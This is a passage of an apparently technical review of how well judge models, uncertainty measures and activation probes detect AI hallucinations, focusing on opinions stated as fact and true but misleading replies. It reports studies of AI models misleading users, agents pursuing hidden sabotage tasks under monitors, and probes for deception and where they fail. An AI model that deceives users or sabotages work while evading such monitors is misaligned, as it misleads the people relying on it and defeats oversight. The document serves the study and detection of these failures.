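None of the five types covers implied falsehood. Under the context inconsistency prompt, the judge should pass a reply if the source supports every substantive claim in it, so it should pass the sentence about deaths. Whether the judge should flag an opinion depends on the prompt. The factual contradiction prompt excludes claims that are merely subjective or unsupported, while the fabrication prompt includes any "subjective, disputed, speculative, or exaggerated assertion" that a reply presents as broadly established, which is close to opinion stated as fact.

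Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors. The table below shows three judges on context inconsistency, with F1 calculated from the error rates that Liu and colleagues report. The first judge is a decision model from the company Perplexity, and GPT-6 Luna is one from OpenAI.

| Judge | Hallucinated replies missed | Clean replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 0.79 |
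| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 0.60 |

GPT-6 Luna has the lowest F1 because it flags most of the clean replies, but it misses almost nothing. A low F1 on misleading dialogue therefore doesn't show that a detector accepted the dialogue as factual. Showing that requires reporting misses and false alarms separately.

### How well the judges caught overclaims

Liu and colleagues used two datasets for fabrication, and only FAVABench contains overclaims. FAVABench is Mishra and colleagues' collection of annotated ChatGPT and Llama answers, which includes statements like the one about Messi. The fabrications in the other dataset, HADTest, are invented things and false attributions that researchers planted one at a time. GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 92.6% on HADTest and 68.4% on FAVABench, so its combined score of 82.1% is a poor measure of how it handles opinions.

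Liu and colleagues also report how many FAVABench replies each of four judges flagged for two groups of fabrication. The last column gives each judge's false-alarm rate on the dataset's clean replies.

| Judge | Invented content flagged | Subjective or unverifiable content flagged | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's model | 67% | 35% | 16% |
| Jev | 85% | 70% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 80% | 48% |
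| GPT-6 Sol | 71% | 54% | 22% |

All four models missed more of the subjective or unverifiable content than of the invented content. GPT-6 Sol missed nearly half of the subjective or unverifiable content. GPT-6 Luna missed much less, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean replies. Both OpenAI models flagged subjective or unverifiable content 32 percentage points more often than clean replies, so Luna seems to flag more readily rather than recognise overclaims better.

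This is the best evidence on recent judges, and it shows that they tend to miss such claims even when the prompt describes them. It doesn't give a rate for opinions alone, because the annotators' "subjective" and "unverifiable" labels are combined. Each judge also gave one verdict per reply, so it may have flagged a reply that contains an opinion because of something else in it. The combined group has only 138 replies, and human annotators often disagreed about which type of error a sentence contained.

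The same four judges showed a similar pattern on documents into which researchers had inserted a contradiction. They flagged 83% to 90% of the documents where the contradiction involved a negation or a number, but only 26% to 40% of those where it involved a perspective or an emotion, a group of just 58 documents.

As a judge, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 69% of its errors across the five types, so having a person review the verdicts it was unsure about would not have helped much.

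### Working out what a speaker implies

To flag the sentence about deaths, a judge must infer what a patient would conclude from it, which depends on the setting. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests this ability by keeping a question's words the same and changing only the context. "Don't you feel cold?" could be an offer to turn on the heating, but when a timid house guest says it to a host sitting beside an open window, it is more likely a request to close the window. The model chooses the implied meaning from five options, each of which would suit some context.

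Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, then selected 400 difficult ones. On these, people averaged 88% and twelve language models scored between 45% (GPT-5 Nano) and 67% (o3). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Asking the models to explain their choices made little difference.

The models Arai and Ren tested erred mostly by reading too much into a remark, whereas earlier studies they cite had found models too literal. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a friendly offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A judge model that made this error would probably raise false alarms by finding insinuations in innocent replies.

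The gap between models and people comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They selected many of the 400 because models and annotators had disagreed about them, and the agreement rule favoured the human score. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. They tested no model from 2026, so a newer judge may do better. The task is easier than a detector's in one respect, because the correct interpretation is one of the options.

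### Judging and speaking are different skills

A model that often misleads people might still be a good judge of misleading replies. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested models as both speakers and judges on the same material. In one task, the speaker answers a question that contains a false presupposition, and the judge decides whether an answer accepts that presupposition. Some of the questions came from Lachenmaier and colleagues' work on German politics.

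All three models in this task were generally better at judging answers than at giving them, although GPT-4o did about equally well at both on one of the two datasets. On that dataset, Mistral-7B rejected the false presupposition in only 2% of its own answers but judged over 30% of answers correctly. That is still poor for a judge, particularly since the prompt stated the false presupposition outright, whereas a detector would first have to find it.

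GPT-4o tended to misjudge cases in which it had itself failed to reject the false premise. On the political questions, it had rejected the premise in 60.9% of the cases it later judged correctly, compared with 4.9% of those it judged incorrectly. This is a reason not to rely on it to check its own replies. For Llama-8B, the relationship was reversed.

Judging was not always easier. In another task, a model had to choose between words such as "a" and "the", where the wrong choice suggests something false about how many things there are. For example, "a sun" suggests that there are several. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but when they judged sentences written by people, GPT-5 was right only about 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 82%.

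Sieker and Zarrieß report accuracy without separating misses from false alarms, so the results don't show which kind of error the judges made more often. Some errors came from formatting rather than a failure to understand. In a third task, on logical deduction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because only 5% of its answers were in a usable format. The study didn't test implicature.

### Telling a belief from a fact

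A judge also has to distinguish "Harbor is the leading clinic" from "One patient thinks Harbor is the leading clinic", because the second can be true even if the first isn't. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models separate belief, knowledge and fact. A typical item contains the statement "I believe that X" followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

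The journal version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", they were only 1.6% less likely to acknowledge it if it was false.

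Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. For the five largest models, accuracy on false claims fell by 18% to 48% when the user claimed to be 100% confident, but remained high at stated confidence levels from 0% to 80%.

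The models seem to have judged whether the claim was true instead of whether somebody believed it. For ordinary verbs of belief, such as "think" and "suppose", their accuracy on false claims was 48.3%. It rose to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check whether the claim was true, and fell to 37.2% when the instructions required a check. An instruction to check facts can therefore make a model worse at recognising that somebody holds a view.

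In a detector, this error would cause false alarms. A judge might flag an accurate report of a patient's opinion because the opinion is wrong or unsupported. The risk may be small in newer models, though, because a judge reads about other people's beliefs, and newer models handled other people's false beliefs nearly as well as their true ones. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models, and neither study asked a model to judge another assistant's reply.

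### What carries over from human deception

Research on lying also offers evidence, but it defines the problem differently. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected arguments in German and English from people who either did or didn't believe them. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against its writer's belief, even if it was factually correct, so a sincere argument for the false claim that camels store water in their humps counted as truthful.

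With a simple prompt, the four language models tested called most of these arguments truthful, so their main error was to miss deception. To find out why, the researchers sorted the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its wrong answers. In collections of opinions and beliefs, it often called a deceptive text truthful because it treated the expression of a personal belief or value as a sign of sincerity.

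The models erred in different directions depending on the prompt. When the smaller models had to reason step by step, they called more texts deceptive, including truthful ones. One such prompt scored an F1 of 0.73 largely because the model labelled everything deceptive. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B mostly returned to calling texts truthful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found a different bias. Models associated vague language with deception, so they misjudged truthful people who were vague because they remembered something imperfectly or were expressing a subjective view. Language models therefore do not consistently trust opinions, and these studies tested older models than the judges in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

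The findings that apply best to model replies are about how a message affects its reader. Giannouris and colleagues draw on studies showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers change how people interpret true statements. These effects can occur whether a person or a model wrote the text. *DECOR* (2026) applies a theory of human deception that describes how a message withholds, distorts or obscures information. The theory also suits model replies because it describes features of the message and the situation.

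Theories about how liars write transfer less well to language models. One theory is that lying takes mental effort, which makes a liar's sentences simpler. Another is that liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie. There is no obvious reason for a language model to do either when it restates a database field. Even in people, these signs had a negligible correlation with deception in the arguments that Velutharambath and colleagues collected.

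The sincerity test's labels don't transfer to hallucination detection. Mistral-7B was wrong to rely on factual accuracy when judging sincerity, but a hallucination detector should check accuracy when it has records. Mistral-7B's trust in personal views would be a mistake in both settings. If an assistant wrote "I honestly believe Harbor is the best clinic for knees", a judge model with the same tendency might pass the sentence because it sounds sincere, without checking what evidence the assistant had.

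## Detectors that use a model's uncertainty or internal state

Some detectors look for signs that the model was guessing when it wrote a reply, whereas classifiers and judge models assess the reply's text. Some of these detectors ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, and others examine the model's internal state as it writes. They don't need a source, so they can cover questions that no document answers. But they measure the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how good its evidence is.

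### Asking the same question ten times

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

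Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other. The method then computes the entropy of the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*. The simplest estimate, which *HalluScan* uses, is the share of samples in that cluster. Suppose a user asks what the leading knee clinic is, and the detector samples ten answers.

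| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name Harbor | 0 |
| Nine name Harbor, one names another clinic | 0.33 |
| Five name Harbor, five name another clinic | 0.69 |
| Each names a different clinic | 2.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the five-five split and passes the unanimous answer, though the records contain no ranking in either case. A view that the model repeats consistently looks reliable whether or not any evidence supports it. The model might name Harbor every time because the clinic's advertising was common in its training data.

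Guesses are easier for these detectors to catch. If an assistant without tracking data says that a package will arrive on Tuesday, other samples may give Wednesday or Friday, and the entropy will be high.

The sentence about deaths at Harbor should score close to 0, because an assistant that reads a zero in the records will probably report it every time. For longer replies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, have a language model write questions that each claim could answer, and sample new answers to those questions. A natural question for this claim is how many patients died from knee surgery at Harbor last year. The answer "none" is consistent and true, and no step in the procedure checks whether Harbor operates on knees.

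These consequences for Harbor follow from the method's design. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on factual questions and mathematical word problems, and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone. The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method isn't designed to catch.

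Grouping by meaning can also cause false alarms. Asked when a television service was launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The detector put these answers in separate clusters and treated the model as uncertain.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often models' errors are systematic. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the format, for example by shuffling the options. A model's overall accuracy stayed nearly the same, but its answers to individual questions often changed. They call this prompt multiplicity.

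On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. The format affected Llama2's answer to about 60% of the questions, but Llama3's to only 31%. In one case, Llama3 recommended the antibiotic tetracycline for a pregnant woman in every version of the question, despite its known risks in pregnancy. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, most errors were persistent.

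Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the scores of four simple detectors differed between correct and incorrect answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. The table shows how many detectors had a significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Benchmark | Correct vs incorrect | Consistent vs inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

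Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such detectors measure consistency, not correctness. Their conclusion is convincing for TruthfulQA but too strong for the other two benchmarks, where most of the detectors did separate right answers from wrong ones. The test compared average scores for each model, so it may have missed differences between individual answers. Still, TruthfulQA is the most relevant of the three to opinion stated as fact, because it tests popular misconceptions, which, like popular opinions, many people assert with confidence.

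In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues classify wrong answers by asking the same question in different ways, without adding hints. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels.

| Label | What happens when the question is rephrased |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one version gets the correct answer. |
| Confabulation | Every version gets a confident wrong answer. |
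| Expressed uncertainty | No version gets the correct answer, and at least one gets an admission of doubt. |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" here means a persistent error, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word, for an arbitrary error.

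Kim and colleagues applied these labels to trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They labelled the errors twice, and the second time some versions of the question included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Both times, the detectors received only the original question. The table shows the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

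| Labelling | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| With the instruction | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |

In the first row, the detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions, which does not fit well with the idea that persistence alone hides an error. The instruction then moved most confabulations into the expressed-uncertainty category, reducing their share of errors from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, which the model kept asserting even when it could admit doubt. That average is a rough guide because miss rates varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

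To apply these labels to an opinion, someone must first decide what the correct answer is. For the question about the leading clinic, the correct answer could be "The records don't rank clinics." A model that named Harbor in every version would then be confabulating. But Kim and colleagues used questions with known factual answers, so the miss rates they reported may not apply to opinions.

A model's uncertainty can also fall within a single reply, because each word it chooses depends on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined runs of consecutive unsupported claims in replies from four Qwen3 models. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. That model's runs contained more than twice as many later claims as first ones.

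If the Harbor assistant followed "the leading clinic" with praise for its experienced knee surgeons, the praise might therefore look more certain than the opinion that led to it. The study covered factual claims, and its averages don't show how many a detector would miss at a given threshold.

### What a probe learns to recognise

As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

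$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the function that converts the total into a score. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the scores match a set of labels, and those labels determine what the probe detects.

The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations for one reply, so they don't require sampling more replies. An accurate probe would also give a low score to an opinion that the model always repeats, because its semantic entropy is low.

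Other probes look for lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model makes but believes to be false. They count the model as believing something if, for example, the conversation contains clear evidence for it. Applied to the Harbor reply, their definition gives the following:

| Statement | Does the reply assert it? | Does the model believe it is false? |
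|---|---|---|
| Harbor is on Mill Street. | Yes | No, the records confirm it. |
| Harbor is the leading clinic for knees. | Yes | No, unless "leading" means busiest. |
| Harbor had no deaths from knee surgery last year. | Yes | No, the records confirm it. |
| Harbor operates on knees. | No | Yes, if it takes last year's zero as evidence. |

The model has reason to disbelieve only the last statement, which the reply doesn't assert. A probe for knowing falsehoods therefore has nothing to detect in the sentence about deaths. The researchers exclude "misleading but true statements" from what they aim to detect.

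Within that scope, the probes work very well. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task. In one set of these tests, SHADE-Arena, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions.

Those results don't show how the probe would respond to a misleading truth. It might still react if a model's activations are similar when it misleads and when it lies. The sabotage tests suggest a way to adapt the method. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This gave the probe an explicit statement to assess, even though the action asserted nothing.

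A detector could similarly ask the Harbor assistant whether its reply gave the user a false impression, and check the answer "No". Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this. It would work only if the model had represented the user's likely conclusion, which an assistant that merely restated a zero may not have done.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes that respond to an instruction to deceive. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. They left out the activations for the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

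This design could in principle detect a true statement that misleads. Besides the generic probe, Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, including partial truth, concealment, evasion and exaggeration. The table gives average AUROC on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic "deceptive person" probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen using separate examples | 0.721 |
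| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The generic probe scored highest, at 0.984, on a game in which the model had to lie. Its lowest score was 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset that pressures models to misstate facts they have learned. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on that dataset.

The 0.797 is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the same dataset. Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably. When the researchers generated replies for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 types but was among the three best probes for only eight.

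In one test, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant omitting information. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the reply as deceptive. The probe for overt lies correctly did not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

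Partial truth and concealment are close to the half-truths that mislead users, so testing the probe on them gives better evidence about implied falsehood than testing it on lies. But the generated examples came from a model instructed to deceive. If the Harbor assistant only repeated a database field, there may be no intent for the probe to detect, even though the user is misled.

### Comparing the families of detector

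*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four language models. It groups detectors by whether they need the model's text alone, the probabilities it assigns to words, or its internal state. The table gives each group's average AUROC as a percentage. The last two columns give TruthfulQA results for semantic entropy and for SAPLMA, a probe trained to recognise wrong answers.

| Model | Text only | Probabilities | Internal state | Semantic entropy, TruthfulQA | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA |
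|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.1 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 55.1 | 76.9 |

The group averages are close, so access to a model's internal state doesn't guarantee better detection. SAPLMA does much better than semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, partly because it learns from labelled examples in the same dataset. CCS, a probe that barely uses labels, averaged only 57% to 60% across all datasets.

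Semantic entropy's low scores on TruthfulQA are consistent with the method missing persistent misconceptions. However, it averaged only 58% to 62% overall, so misconceptions can't fully explain the low scores. The benchmark also used five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used.

None of the benchmark's 17 datasets is designed to test opinion stated as fact or falsehood by implication. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and XSum's news summaries may include opinions, but the benchmark gives each reply a single label and doesn't record why a reply is wrong. It therefore measures how well detectors recognise wrong answers. The conclusion that many detectors would pass a consistently repeated opinion, or a true but misleading sentence, is based on what they calculate or learn to predict.

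GPT-4o-mini assigns the labels by comparing each reply with reference answers, so a detector that flagged a true reply for implying something false would probably score lower.

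## How test dialogues are produced

To test whether a detector catches opinion stated as fact and implied falsehood, researchers need dialogues that contain these errors and similar dialogues that don't. No dialogue benchmark appears to label both errors as separate types. The closest substitute is an error analysis that gives an example of each but no scores for either.

### An error analysis that names both forms

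*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) presents a detector that splits a conversation into claims, finds evidence with Google's AI search, and labels each claim true, false or unverifiable. If any claim is false, the detector labels the whole conversation false. Its claim extractor has instructions to extract every claim "whether verifiable or not", so opinions reach the checking step, whereas many extractors keep only verifiable claims.

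Eldifrawi and colleagues tested it on 245 dialogues from *DiaHalu*, a benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) in which two language models talk to each other. According to the benchmark's labels, 123 of these dialogues contained a factual error and 122 contained no hallucination. (DiaHalu calls its factual errors "non-factual", in the common sense of "false".) GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 judged the same dialogues directly. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Eldifrawi and colleagues report.

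| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 101 | 11 | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 10 | 64 | 58 |
| CAAFC | 115 | 8 | 65 | 57 |

CAAFC got one more dialogue right than GPT-5.2, which is no real difference, and both wrongly flagged more than half of the sound dialogues.

Eldifrawi and colleagues then describe two patterns in the hallucinations that CAAFC caught and both GPT models missed: opinions presented as facts and misinformation conveyed indirectly. GPT-5.2 missed only ten hallucinated dialogues in total, so these patterns come from at most ten dialogues.

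Their example of the first pattern, a conversation about getting wet in summer, is a poor one. The assistant remarks that "some people might enjoy the feeling of water on their skin". CAAFC's extractor dropped the hedges "some" and "might", and its checker labelled the resulting claim false because the evidence described it as subjective. The checker's instructions allow that label only if the evidence contradicts the claim. In the same conversation, the checker labelled "Water activities and sports can be fun" true, although the evidence described that as subjective too. CAAFC's verdict matched the benchmark's label, but CAAFC reached it by deleting the hedges that made the opinion acceptable.

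In the example of indirect misinformation, one member of a couple wants to honeymoon on a tropical beach and the other in a European city. They settle on Paris, which one of them says would combine a city adventure with "some relaxation on a tropical beach". CAAFC extracted the claim that Paris offers a tropical beach and rejected it. The speaker nearly states that falsehood outright, so the example is easier than the sentence about deaths at Harbor Clinic, where no words in the reply refer to the number of operations.

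CAAFC also drew some inferences that its developers count as mistakes. In a dialogue about the war film *Fury*, an assistant comments on the film and then asks whether the user likes "movies about war that were converted from video games". CAAFC interpreted this as implying that *Fury* was based on a video game, which is false, and flagged the reply. Another model given the same task did not flag it. Eldifrawi and colleagues class the flag as a misinterpretation, but a user who had never heard of the film could easily draw the same conclusion. The test data has no label for implied falsehoods, so it can't show whether the reply contains one.

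### Four sources of hallucinated dialogue

A benchmark for the two forms would need test dialogues, which researchers have obtained in four main ways. Methods that give researchers more control produce dialogues that are less like ordinary use.

| Method | What researchers control | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Select real conversations | Which conversations to keep | The mix of topics and formats, and the age of the models |
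| Let two models talk | Topics, roles and models | The user, who has no real question or decision |
| Have a model write hallucinations to order | The type and number of errors | The errors, which may be unlike spontaneous ones |
| Fork a sound dialogue | The type of error and the turn where it starts | The user, and the assistant's reason for going wrong |

### Conversations from real use

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) object in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* that researchers induced or simulated the errors in most benchmarks. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 400 dialogues from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and 25 language models from April to August 2023. Each dialogue has two queries and two replies. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%).

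The conversations are real but not representative of what people ask. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and queries of 3 to 156 words. They removed unsafe content and any conversation with a redacted name. They grouped the rest by topic and dropped the groups that were mainly requests for stories or code, because such writing is hard to judge objectively. About 25,600 dialogues remained, and they chose those closest to the centre of each group, which favours typical questions.

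Vicuna-13B wrote the replies in 45.75% of the dialogues, and the newest models used date from 2023. The 31.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often current assistants hallucinate.

The labels also don't obviously cover opinion or implication. A reply counts as a hallucination if it conflicts with known facts (157 replies), the user's input (85) or the earlier conversation (9). "It is the leading clinic for knees" may conflict with none of these. Some replies labeled as conflicting with the user's input contain only true statements. In one, a user asks how to make amphetamine, and the model describes the drug instead. But annotators would probably not give the sentence about deaths at Harbor this label, because it looks like an answer to the question.

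These labels may have affected the hallucination rates by topic. The rate was 60% for mathematics, 60% for dates and times, 20% for life advice, and zero for a group covering philosophy, definitions and legal concepts. The models may have done better on the subjects with low rates, or they may have overclaimed there in ways the three categories don't cover. The 400 dialogues cover 24 topics, so some of the groups are small.

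Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight models as detectors. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9%, compared with 47.8% for flagging every reply. When the detectors also saw the first exchange while judging the second, Qwen's precision rose from 63.3% to 68.5% and its recall fell from 64.5% to 60.6%. F1 fell slightly for the other five models. These scores suggest that adding context won't necessarily help, even though implied falsehood depends on it. They don't show how the detectors would handle implied falsehood or opinion stated as fact.

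In a real conversation, the user's next message can show what an actual person concluded from the reply, which a simulation can't do. If the person asking about Harbor answered "Great, how do I book my operation there?", annotators would have direct evidence that the reply had misled someone. Every first reply in AuthenHallu has a follow-up message, but the labels don't record what users believed after reading the reply.

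### Two models in conversation

To build DiaHalu, Chen and colleagues gave two copies of ChatGPT-3.5, or two copies of GPT-4, a topic and instructions for a conversation. The conversations cover knowledge questions, practical tasks such as bookings, casual chat, and mathematics problems. For knowledge questions and practical tasks, one copy played the user. The researchers rewrote any of that copy's turns that didn't sound human, then had the models continue the conversation.

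They generated about 4,000 dialogues and kept 1,103, after removing badly formatted ones and some that were too similar to others. They removed the similar ones partly to balance the number of sound and hallucinated dialogues, so the final share of hallucinated dialogues, 43.2%, is partly a result of their selection.

The method lets researchers choose the subject of the dialogues. Chen and colleagues took many topics from existing question sets, including the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. To elicit opinions stated as fact, researchers could similarly start conversations about choosing a clinic or judging a film. The method's weakness is that a model simulates the user. The model isn't going to have an operation and may not ask the questions a patient would. A false belief also does it no harm, so the dialogue gives no evidence that a reply misled anybody.

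To make the conversations sound natural, Chen and colleagues removed phrases typical of GPT models, such as "I am an AI, so I cannot answer the corresponding question". In a test of guesses stated as fact, removing such a phrase could also turn an honest reply into a misleading one. Researchers editing dialogues for such a test would have to keep every hedge and disclaimer.

One of DiaHalu's five types, "overreliance", is close to a false presupposition. The model relies too heavily on the conversation and gives a serious answer to something that is wrong or unanswerable, as an assistant might if asked about waiting times for surgery that a clinic doesn't offer. Chen and colleagues had three models detect hallucinations and name the type. GPT-4's F1 was 55.7% for reasoning errors, 29.4% for factual errors and 4.7% for overreliance. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% on overreliance and ChatGPT-3.5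 scored zero.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are better at detecting some types of error. In the test by Eldifrawi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 113 of the 123 dialogues with factual errors, while GPT-4 caught 22. But that test excluded overreliance, the type closest to implied falsehood, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at detecting that too.

### Hallucinations written to order

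A model can also produce hallucinations on request. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes both requested and spontaneous errors, so the two can be compared. It starts from 4,094 dialogues in FaithDial, which Dziri and colleagues made by editing unsupported replies until the source supported them. At each of 18,357 points where the assistant speaks, five models each wrote a normal reply, and GPT-4 labelled the results. GPT-4 also wrote two hallucinated replies for each point, one with a factual error and one unfaithful to the source. The original FaithDial replies were used as examples without hallucinations.

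| Part of HalluDial | Sound replies | Hallucinated replies | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal replies from five models | 70,079 | 21,706 | 23.6% |
| Replies written to order, with FaithDial's originals | 18,357 | 36,714 | 66.7% |

The total is 146,856 replies, far more than human annotators could label at reasonable cost. The researchers also know what kind of error each reply should contain, because they specified it.

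Luo and colleagues report that most models detected hallucinations better in the part with errors GPT-4 wrote on request, and suggest that spontaneous errors are more varied and complex. That is plausible, since GPT-4 was given the source and a correct reply and may have written more obvious errors than a model makes by accident. But some of the difference comes from the share of hallucinated replies in each part, shown in the table. Llama-2-7B correctly classified 66.8% of the replies in this part and 23.8% of the normally generated ones. Its accuracy matches the share of hallucinations in each part because it flagged nearly every reply.

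Balanced accuracy, which gives sound and hallucinated replies equal weight, corrects for this. By that measure, Llama-2-7B was at chance on both parts. Llama-2-70B scored 53.6% on the part written on request and 56.7% on normal replies, so the requested errors were, if anything, harder for it to detect.

A detector can also learn the style of the model that wrote the hallucinations. Luo and colleagues trained a small detector, HalluJudge, on part of the data, and it correctly classified about 86.5% of the remaining replies. It did especially well on hallucinations that GPT-4 was instructed to write. The team attributes its weaker results on normal replies to its size, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4's hallucinations shared a style that the detector had learned.

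Writing dialogues to order is useful for studying implied falsehood, because spontaneous cases are hard to find and annotators may not notice them. A researcher could give GPT-4 or a newer model the Harbor records and ask for a true reply that leaves the user believing something false. The researcher would then know which false belief to look for. However, a model instructed to mislead may produce unusually careful wording, and a detector that learned to spot this wording would still miss an assistant that misleads without being instructed to, by repeating a zero from a database.

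### Forking a sound dialogue

Forking keeps most of a dialogue fixed and changes it from a chosen turn onwards. Burdisso and colleagues used forking to build DialFork, which targets procedural hallucination, such as skipping or repeating steps of a task.

Burdisso and colleagues based DialFork on STAR, an older collection of dialogues in which people acted out 24 tasks, such as booking a ride or a doctor's appointment. STAR includes a chart of the correct steps for each task and the instructions the actors received. They gave these instructions to two copies of the model Gemma4-31B, one playing the user and the other the system. This produced 2,134 dialogues that were sound and long enough to fork.

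To make a fork, they ran the same scenario again with the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so the opening turns came out as before. Just before the chosen turn, they inserted an instruction that made the system go wrong. If the system speaks *T* times in the original dialogue, the four fork points are

$$t_k = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(k-1)\,T}{4}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

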